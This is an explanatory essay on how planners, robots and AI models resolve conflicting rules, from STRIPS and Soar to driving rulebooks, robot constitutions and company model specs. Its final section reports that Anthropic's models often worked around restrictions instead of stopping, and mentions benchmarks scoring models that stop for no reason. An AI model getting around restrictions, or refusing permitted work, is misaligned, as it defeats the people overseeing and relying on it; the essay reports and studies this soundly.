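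STRIPS needs a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of actions. Each action's description lists what must be true before the robot can perform it, what becomes true afterwards and what stops being true. STRIPS assumes that everything else stays the same. Otherwise, it would have to prove after every movement that the furniture was still in the same place.

In Nilsson and Fikes's worked example, a robot is at *a*, object B is at *b* and object C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. The robot can go to a place or push an object from one place to another. STRIPS compares the situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. Pushing C away from *c* would help, but the robot must first go to *c*. The program leaves C's destination blank at first. Pushing B to *k* requires the robot to be at *b*, so the program fills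 in *b* as C's destination, without having been instructed to use the first push to reach the second object. The finished plan is to go to *c*, push C to *b*, and push B to *k*.

The blocked press needs five actions:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put blank on table | Gripper holds blank, table is empty | Blank is on table, gripper is empty | Gripper holds blank, table is empty |
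| Take blank from table | Blank is on table, gripper is empty | Gripper holds blank, table is empty | Blank is on table, gripper is empty |
| Unload die | Part is in die, gripper is empty | Gripper holds part, die is empty | Part is in die, gripper is empty |
| Put part on conveyor | Gripper holds part | Part is on conveyor, gripper is empty | Gripper holds part |
| Load die | Gripper holds blank, die is empty | Blank is in die, gripper is empty | Gripper holds blank, die is empty |

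At the start, the gripper holds the blank, the part is in the die and the table is empty. The goal is to have the blank in the die. A planner that works like STRIPS can reason as follows:

1. Only "load die" puts the blank in the die. The gripper holds the blank, as required, but the die is not empty.
2. Only "unload die" empties the die, and it needs an empty gripper.
3. Loading the die would empty the gripper, but it needs an empty die, which leads back to the previous problem. Putting the part on the conveyor would also empty the gripper, but the part is still in the die. That leaves putting the blank on the table, which the robot can do at once.
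4. The robot can then unload the die.
5. The die is now empty, but the gripper holds the part instead of the blank. The planner therefore adds two actions, putting the part on the conveyor and taking the blank from the table.
6. The robot can now load the die.

This plan solves the deadlock because the planner compares whole sequences of actions. The set *A* in the definition of a conflict includes a way to get the blank into the die if it contains sequences of five actions, but not if it contains only the robot's next movement.

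An engineer could have written the same steps into the robot's program, but only after foreseeing the deadlock. With a planner, the engineer describes the table once, and the planner can use it whenever it helps. Without that description, the planner runs out of possibilities to search and reports failure. If the engineer instead describes a more general action, putting the blank on any free surface, and lists the rack as a surface, the planner can send the blank back to the rack.

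A planner can also take account of harm if its designers include it. Suppose each movement also requires that nobody is within reach. If a person is leaning on the table, the planner looks for another surface, and if there isn't one, it finds no plan. But if the designers leave people out of the description, the planner will put the blank on the table even if someone is leaning on it. A planner can also miss a safe option because of missing facts, as in the freezing robot problem, where the planner did not allow for people making way.

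Looking back on the program, Fikes and Nilsson write that planning research concentrated on this kind of problem for many years, often describing actions the way STRIPS did.

### Soar and the impasse

A system can find an alternative by planning ahead, or by searching for one only when its ordinary rules fail to settle what to do. Soar, a rule-based system designed as a model of general intelligence, takes the second approach. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) dates Soar's first version to 1982 and credits it to John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom.

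Soar's rules propose actions, called operators, and express preferences among them. If one operator is clearly preferred, Soar selects it. If not, Soar registers an *impasse* and, as *NL2GenSym* (2025) explains, automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. According to *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025), Soar can then plan, search its memory for facts and past events, or interact with its surroundings. When it finds an action, it stores the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking.

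OPS5 chose between the weld and hold rules by fixed tests, whereas a Soar program can reason about the choice. Suppose a part is ready, a person is near, and the program proposes both actions without preferring either. This is an impasse, and resolving it becomes a subgoal. If the program has rules that predict the results, it can work out that welding would endanger the person and holding would only delay the job. It then prefers to hold, and chunking produces a rule that makes the same choice next time without an impasse. If another rule proposes welding the far seam, the program can consider that too.

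An impasse in Soar covers more than conflicting directives. It occurs whenever Soar lacks the knowledge to select or apply an action, so a tie between two equally good actions can cause one, as can a missing rule. This helps a stalled robot because it can start looking for a way out without first identifying the cause.

Soar can still get stuck, because a subgoal can lead to another impasse, which creates a further subgoal. *NL2GenSym* notes that in theory this nesting can go on forever, so a robot would need a time limit and a safe action to take when time ran out. Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, can also generalise beyond what strictly follows from the facts if the reasoning in the subgoal did so, according to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*. A robot that once welded safely near a seated person might learn a rule that also allows welding near someone walking past.

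### Recovering from errors on a real arm

Engineers in the 1980s had the more modest aim of getting an industrial robot working again after something went wrong. Smith and Gini (1992), in *Error management for robot programming*, report a common belief among robotics engineers that less than 20 per cent of a robot's code described its task, and that the rest was there to detect errors and prevent disasters.

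Lee, Barnes and Hardy (1983), in *Knowledge Based Error Recovery in Industrial Robots*, proposed adding a store of knowledge to an existing factory work cell. The store would include a model of the events that made up the task, to help a program interpret sensor readings and diagnose errors. They thought the usual methods for making computers fault-tolerant were inadequate, and described their system as closer to a sensor-driven expert system than to a planner that models physical objects. The group later developed AFFIRM, the Aberystwyth supervisory system, which Smith and Gini thought focused more on diagnosing errors than on recovering from them.

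*Towards Automatic Error Recovery in Robot Programs*, a paper by Gini and Gini at the same conference, showed how recovery might work. It points out that a program can run well hundreds of times and then stop because of a spot of oil on a part. Gini and Gini's method describes the effects of each instruction much as STRIPS does. After each instruction, a monitoring program compares the expected state with the sensor readings. If the hand should be holding an object but is empty, a recovery rule locates the next object and has the arm pick it up. The original program then continues from where it stopped. Gini and Gini had not yet addressed when it should continue from a different step, which matters at a press, where restarting at the wrong step caused the deadlock.

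Smith and Gini built a working system around an IBM arm with force sensors in its gripper. The arm moved plastic couplers between storage slots and a fixture. The programmer gave the system a list of parts and places, including a spare coupler and a spot above a bin for unwanted parts. When something went wrong, the system filled in a general recovery plan:

1. Raise the arm clear of the equipment.
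2. Discard the part in the gripper, if there is one.
3. If something seems to be blocking the destination, ask the operator to clear it.
4. If there is no spare part, ask for one.
5. Take the new part to where the old one should have gone.
6. Go back to the original task.

The researchers then interfered with the arm by hitting it, pulling parts out of its gripper, putting objects in its way and taking away parts it was about to pick up. In four runs, the system recovered 14 times. It fetched another part in nine cases, and in the other five it discarded a part first. Two of the recoveries began while the arm was still recovering from an earlier error.

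As in the 1970 patent, the third option here was to discard the bad part and fetch another. The drum-controlled arm could do this only at one taught position and for one fault. Smith and Gini's system could do it at many points in the task, because it worked out the movements from its list of parts and places. But a person had still supplied the general plan, the bin and the spare.

The runs ended when the system met an error it could not handle. In two cases, a part hit an object too gently for the sensors to register a collision. In another, an operator supplied spare parts that the system had not requested. The arm could reach them, but the system did not account for them because they were missing from its model.

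The remaining failure is the most relevant to the common account. The arm collided with an obstructed part, and the force on the gripper was too high. The system had no recovery plan that ignored this reading, so the next movement commands, which were meant to correct the problem, failed with the same error. This fits the pattern of a protective rule stopping a work command, though the rule concerned force on the gripper and there is no sign that a person was in danger.

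### MacGyver problems

The unrequested spare parts show the limit of planning with a fixed model. A planner can combine the actions and objects in its model in new ways, but it cannot use an object that the model leaves out. The researchers Sarathy and Scheutz named the resulting problems after MacGyver, the television hero who escapes danger using whatever is lying around.

A *MacGyver problem* is one whose goal the robot cannot reach with its current knowledge and abilities, although a solution may exist in the world around it. If *M* is the robot's model, *R*(*M*) the set of situations it can reach by planning with *M*, and *g* the goal, then at the start

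*g* ∉ *R*(*M*).

*The MacGyver Test* (2017) describes how the robot can change this. It has to add something to its model, such as an observation, a piece of advice or a fact about its own body. If *E* is the addition, the new model is *M* ∪ *E*. The robot continues until

*g* ∈ *R*(*M* ∪ *E*),

and from then on it has an ordinary planning problem. It may also remove things from the model along the way.

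The blocked press becomes a MacGyver problem if there is no table and no other known place for the blank. The planner fails because the gripper and the die each have to be empty before the other can be emptied. Suppose a camera then detects a toolbox with a flat lid. Once the robot adds the lid to its model as a surface that can hold the blank, the rest of the plan is the same as before.

The hard part is knowing what to look for, because a camera can supply thousands of facts about a workshop and most have nothing to do with the press. The robot also can't tell from its failed plan whether a solution exists. It might find a toolbox after ten seconds, or it might search all afternoon in a room without one, which would be another kind of stall.

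*Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) addresses part of this problem with robots that build a tool from available objects. It contrasts this with earlier programs that searched large stores of knowledge for alternative uses of objects, and with robots that discovered new actions they could perform. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) favours Sarathy and Scheutz's definition over an older one based on new uses for objects, because the older one leaves out many creative problems. One example is Powell's use of the First Law, which solves the problem without a new tool.

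Language models made it possible to test this on a large scale because they start with broad knowledge of everyday objects. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 1,600 practical problems that call for unusual uses of objects and gave them to people and language models. People did well on familiar tasks but struggled where they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often suggested physically impossible solutions. They did better when asked to check their solutions step by step, or to think of many uses for the objects before narrowing them down.

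The result comes from 2023 models, and newer ones are far more capable, so it is weak evidence of what models can do now. But those models failed in a way that a Unimate could not. An operator had to drive the Unimate's arm to every position before recording it, so each step had been physically possible at least once. A language model can suggest thousands of alternatives, but something else has to check whether the arm can carry them out.

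### Is a new combination really new?

STRIPS only rearranges actions that its programmers supplied, so some people would say it never produces a new idea. This is partly right, because however it rearranged those actions, the planner could not have used the toolbox before the toolbox was in its model.

But a stalled robot only needs an action, or a sequence of actions, that satisfies all its directives, and the plan for the blocked press does this whether or not it counts as creative. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. Five actions can form 3,125 sequences of five steps, and twelve can form about 62 billion sequences of ten. Most of these are impossible or useless, but no programmer could have checked them all in advance.

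The objection would also apply to people. Powell walks into the sunlight and calls for help, both of which he could do before he arrived on Mercury. If his solution is new, it is because of how he combines these familiar actions and what he expects them to achieve. Unlike STRIPS, Powell also changes which rules he treats as part of the problem.

### Did factories want robots to improvise?

In practice, factories also had little use for robots that improvised. An arm that always follows the same path is easy to fence off, and workers can learn where it will go. The factory loses some production if the arm stops at a blocked press, but an arm that looks for somewhere else to put a hot blank may choose a place where someone is standing.

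This explains well why early robots had fixed repertoires, and it makes the common account's "could not think of a third course" sound less like a defect. A stop that brings a technician to the machine can be a sensible design, especially if the controller cannot detect people.

Still, factories wanted robots to recover from errors. In *Errors, failures and disasters*, a chapter of a 1989 textbook, Lee calls automatic recovery "extremely desirable" because it could reduce the time lost to repairs and protect equipment from damage. Gini and Gini wanted robots that could work unattended at night. Engineers were already writing recovery routines by hand, which suggests they wanted alternatives they had chosen themselves.

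Smith and Gini also had technical reasons for caution. Their earlier paper, *Reliable real time robot operation*, warns that automated reasoning was seldom fast enough for industrial robots in time-critical situations. Their solution was to use one computer to run the arm and another to work out recoveries while the arm was stopped. They also cite a proof that no general procedure can generate a complete set of recovery routines, so even a well-prepared robot will sometimes meet an error its routines do not cover.

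A robot's actions can be planned and still be predictable, because STRIPS produces its plan before the robot moves. An engineer could describe the blocked press to a planner, check the five steps it returned, and record them for a playback robot to repeat.

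## Relaxing a rule, asking and refusing

If a planner searches every sequence of actions open to a robot and finds that each one breaks a directive, the directives really do conflict. The robot can still break one on purpose, ask a person to change one, or refuse the order.

### Breaking as little as possible

Least-violation planning, also called minimum-violation planning, lets a robot break its rules when it has to, but as little as possible. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes such a planner and a trial with a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore. A stalled vehicle blocked the cart's lane, so the cart drove around it through the oncoming lane, then returned to its own lane. Without the road rules, the best path would have cut through the oncoming lane to the goal.

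The planner needs some measure of how bad each violation is. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attaches a penalty to each rule and looks for the plan that minimises the penalties. Its example is a car that should avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles and stay in the correct lane. Some planners add up the penalties, while others use a strict ranking of the rules, which mathematicians call "lexicographic". Researchers were still developing lexicographic planners in 2026, as in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

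A program can also relax whole rules one after another. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the planner first looks for a path that keeps every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the least important rule and looks again. In one scenario, the planner only had to relax the minimum speed rule. The car drove below that speed for part of the way and kept all its other rules.

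The same work compares two paths near a pedestrian. One came slightly too close, with a violation score of 0.01, and also left its lane and crowded other vehicles. The planner's path kept the full distance from the pedestrian, but left its lane and drove too slowly. Clearance from pedestrians was the top rule, so even a violation of 0.01 would have outweighed any amount of slow driving.

### Rulebooks

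A company that writes rules for a self-driving car may not want to rank every rule against every other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebooks that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unordered.

Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome. Zero means the car kept the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. Censi and colleagues prefer graded scores to pass or fail. If a speed limit only scores 0 or 1, a car that has already exceeded it can't improve its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps the score lower. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest scoring the energy that the crash transfers to the person's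 body, so that the car still brakes as hard as it can.

To compare two outcomes, look for rules on which the first does worse. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if a more important rule makes up for every such loss:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranking rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

In one of their examples, a car finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

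| Path | Blocked | Crosses lane line | Too close to obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: continue up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| *c*: cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| *d*: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against blocked paths ranks highest and the preference for short paths lowest. The rules about the lane line and the distance from the obstacle lie between them, and neither outranks the other. All three paths past the obstacle are therefore better than *a*, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. But *b* and *c* are incomparable, because *b* does better on the lane line and *c* does better on distance.

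This is different from a tie. Adding a handful of hay to one of two equally good bales makes it the better one, but shortening *b* by a metre would not make it better than *c*, because length ranks below the rules on which they differ. A robot that waited for one path to be better could therefore wait indefinitely, even though either path is acceptable. Censi and colleagues avoid this by having developers fill the gaps in the ranking before a car uses the rulebook. Their planner kept the car in its lane and passed close to a parked vehicle when they ranked the lane line higher, and crossed the line when they ranked distance higher.

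A planner that uses a rulebook chooses the least terrible outcome even when every outcome is terrible, so no situation counts as impossible. In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, and moved slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second each second. It needed 9.5²/(2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 metres, to stop, so a planner that required a collision-free path would have found none.

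With a rule that treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. The researchers then made it more important to avoid collisions for which the car would be at fault than collisions that someone else caused. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. That may serve the company's legal interests better than the safety of the people in the two vehicles. Censi and colleagues think that national regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability after public debate.

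NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. The team estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### A car behind a broken-down van

A ranking of rules that always selects an action can still leave a vehicle stuck, because the selected action may be to wait. Suppose a van has broken down in a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. The car behind it has three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, do not cross the line, and make progress. A score of 1 means that a rule is violated.

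| Action | Collision | Crosses line | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross when the other lane is clear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross now, into oncoming traffic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every action breaks a rule, so the directives conflict. A strict ranking discards crossing now because it would cause a collision, then discards crossing once the road is clear because that breaks the rule about the line, which leaves only waiting. A second later the scores are the same, so the car waits until somebody tows the van away.

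The planner considered all the actions and compared complete manoeuvres, and waiting is the correct output for these rules in this order. A faster computer or better traffic predictions would not get the car moving.

The simplest repair is to rank progress above the lane line. The car then crosses when the other lane is clear, but it would also cross to get past a taxi that had stopped for ten seconds to let somebody out. Censi and colleagues' rulebook is more selective. It ranks a specific rule about blocked paths above the lane line, while ordinary progress can stay near the bottom.

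Another repair is an exception that allows the car to cross the line when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the other side is clear. Crossing when clear then scores (0, 0, 0), which removes the conflict. But the exception works only if it describes a blocked lane accurately. Vehicles queuing at a red light are also stationary, as was the row of highway patrol cars that a Waymo car tried to get around.

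The car can apply a time limit on waiting without determining why the van has stopped. Suppose a new rule forbids waiting behind an obstacle for more than 60 seconds, and ranks below the rule against collisions but above the rule against crossing the line. For the first minute, waiting breaks only the progress rule, so the car waits. After that, waiting also breaks the new rule, so the car crosses the line at the next gap in traffic. If there is no gap, it stays where it is, because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

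A weighted combination handles the same limit less safely. If each second of waiting adds 1 penalty point, crossing the line adds 30 and a collision adds 1,000, the car crosses a clear lane after 30 seconds, which is sensible. But if the lane never clears, then after 1,030 seconds, or about 17 minutes, driving into the oncoming traffic carries a lower penalty than waiting.

How long the car waits also depends on how far ahead it plans. If a planner predicts with certainty that the van will not move, it can calculate that the car will have to cross the line whether or not it waits, so the car crosses at once. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the van will drive off within a minute, waiting that long lowers the chance of crossing the line from 100 per cent to 70, so the car waits.

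### Learning from cases how to balance duties

Programmers have to think of each exception or time limit before they can write it. An alternative is to give a program cases in which people have already judged what to do, and have it infer the principle. Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, describe this method in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They start from *prima facie* duties, which a person should normally follow but which another duty can sometimes override. For example, people should normally keep their promises, but breaking a trivial promise is right if it prevents serious harm.

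Their test case was a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. Its duties were to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's right to decide. The program derived a general principle from a set of cases. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare.

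The Andersons put this principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, and the same figures for the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the greatest harm is 4 units and builds up steadily over eight hours, and that the principle requires a reminder at 1 unit and an e-mail to the doctor at 3. Nao would remind the patient after two hours and e-mail the doctor after six. If missing a vitamin pill could never cause more than half a unit of harm, Nao would do neither.

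The robot therefore has a limit on waiting that depends on what is at stake, though nobody set it directly. Nao also avoids the balance that trapped Speedy, because moving away does not stop the harm from growing over time until the robot acts.

The method has a narrow range so far. Nao could only choose among a few options, such as reminding the patient again or accepting the refusal. The program learned its principle during design, so it would apply the same principle to a patient whose situation differed from all the cases it had learned from. The Andersons recommend that machines make no decisions of their own where ethicists disagree. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the cases in which a robot would most need a principle.

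### Questioning an order

The Andersons mention a case from Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man" in which bullies order a robot to dismantle himself. The Second Law requires him to obey, and he cannot defend himself without harming them. If the robot could refuse an improper order, he would not need to fight anyone.

In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, described software that lets a robot turn down an order and explain why. It relies on *felicity conditions*, which linguists and philosophers use to describe when a request is in order. The Next Web's *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015) sums them up as the context, the ability to carry out the command, and the trustworthiness of the person who gives it. The robot checks five things before it accepts an order:

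1. whether it has the knowledge to do what the person wants;
2. whether its body can do it;
3. whether it can do it now, given its other goals;
4. whether the person's role entitles them to give the order;
5. whether the action would break a rule.

If a check fails, the robot uses the failed condition as its reason for refusing. In a demonstration, a person told a small robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused because there was no support ahead. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked off the edge.

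In that exchange, the order to walk and the rule against falling both stayed in force, but the promise changed the predicted result of walking, so walking satisfied both. A robot that gives a reason for refusing can prompt people to supply a fact it lacked, whereas one that simply stands still leaves them to guess why. If Speedy had come back and reported the gas, Donovan could have sent it to another pool straight away. However, a promise can be false, so it matters who makes it.

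Other conflicts need a person to change a directive. A car behind the van could ask its remote operator for permission to cross the line. This is often better than a built-in exception because the operator may recognise a police roadblock, but it depends on an operator being available. Ten operators who spend a minute on each question can answer 600 an hour. If a fleet normally sends 300 an hour, the waits are short. If a power cut produces 2,000 questions in an hour, the operators need three hours and twenty minutes to answer them. Waymo had a surge like this, on some scale, during a power cut in San Francisco. Asking works best when the robots' problems are unrelated, because a shared problem makes many of them ask at once.

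A robot that asks for permission also needs a plan for when nobody replies. If it waits for approval, it will stall, but if it goes ahead unless somebody objects, it may do damage before anyone has read the message. Waiting suits a robot about to drill into a wall, since the hole is permanent and a delay does little harm. It doesn't suit Nao, because harm occurs while it waits. If the doctor in the example usually takes two hours to read e-mail, a message sent after six hours would be read too late to prevent the full 4 units of harm, so Nao should send it after four hours.

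Asking too often also causes trouble, because an operator who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row will probably approve the next one without checking it.

### Constitutions for robots

Most of these methods need an engineer to turn each rule into a score or a formula. Robots that run on language models can take their rules in ordinary sentences. Sermanet and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that tested the Three Laws on language models, also had a model write new robot constitutions from pictures:

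1. They took an image from a camera on a robot or a person in a home or office.
2. A model suggested adding something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it.
3. The model described possible situations for the robot and wrote good and bad instructions for each.
4. It then wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

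Thousands of such rules overlap and may clash. The team's best method of combining them adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict with the existing rules. As with the robot in the porch, conflicts are checked for in advance, but here a language model checks by reading instead of by proof, and it can miss some. One resulting constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action and also not to hesitate to activate emergency systems. The robot cannot follow both rules if the only person in the room is unconscious and so unable to consent.

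The team also used a model to repair rules that were too absolute. The model invented a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, wrote an amendment, and repeated this until it found no more. The First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the model amended it to require minimising harm. Amendments raised one generated constitution's agreement with people's judgments from 68.7 per cent to 80.6 per cent, but the same process made the Three Laws worse.

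When a language model finds that an instruction breaks a rule, it can look for a way to follow the instruction safely. The researchers described a robot chef that was told to leave the kitchen while the stove was on. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that this broke the constitution, named the relevant rule, and proposed turning off the stove first. The robot could then leave without creating a fire hazard, instead of having to refuse or obey the instruction as given. The case is easy because a cook who leaves the kitchen rarely needs the stove on.

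Sermanet and colleagues expect different places to need different rules. A factory might want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital needs them to keep working near people. They also propose a separate "safety brain", which they had not built, to check instructions before they reach the robot's body. It resembles the guard circuit that stops an arm whatever its program is doing.

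Later tests cover more of what a working robot has to do. *ARC* lists three weaknesses that models showed on Google DeepMind's second ASIMOV benchmark: they handled text better than video, they reasoned poorly about the limits of a particular robot's body, and the small models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones. In July 2026 the company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it measures whether a model refuses to send unsafe commands to the robot, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. These are close to Briggs and Scheutz's checks.

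In *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), Cui, Zhao and colleagues argue that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgments do not show whether a model understands a hazard and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. Even the best existing model they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, made a completely correct decision in only 56.1 per cent of the single-moment tasks and 61.5 per cent of the longer ones. A wrong decision could mean either carrying on when the robot should have stopped or stopping for no reason, and only the second would resemble the paralysis in the common account.

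### Rules and judgment

The choice between ranking rules and relying on judgment now also comes up for AI models without bodies. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

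In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central argument that a model that only follows instructions literally is least useful "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". The van is such a case if whoever wrote the rule about the line was thinking of overtaking and not of breakdowns. But a model that privately decides what people really want takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's answer is that the model should point out what a person may have overlooked and leave the choice to them.

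Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, relies more on judgment. Anthropic published a long version in January 2026 that generally puts good values and judgment ahead of strict rules, because rules don't cover every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

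A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had made a case for written rules. It accepts that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but argues that intelligence does not settle how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people outside the company could not debate where the limits should be, or tell whether a surprising answer was a mistake or a policy. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, so a specific rule can be more reliable than a guess.

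The argument about public debate seems the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Better models may need fewer rules about how to pass a van, but people who share the road with self-driving cars will still want to know in advance when one may cross the line.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, its models had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. This is the opposite of the paralysis in the common account, and a reason to be careful about praising machines for finding another way, because a third option has to satisfy the restriction rather than just get past it. OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that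 its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Neither company relies on judgment alone. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models should follow the one with more authority. The company's own firm limits come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. This order depends mainly on who gave the instructions, whereas Asimov's laws are ranked by what they protect. Most of OpenAI's firm limits are prohibitions, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Anthropic's constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and it points out that a model can always obey all of them at once by refusing.

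In the notation for conflicts, refusing belongs to every *P*, so the overlap is never empty. The First Law does not always allow refusing, because it bans harmful inaction. A robot's prohibitions can also rule out refusing, because its body stays where it is when it refuses. If a queue of traffic stops a car on a railway crossing, a rule against hitting the car in front can conflict with a rule against standing on the tracks, and doing nothing breaks the second rule.
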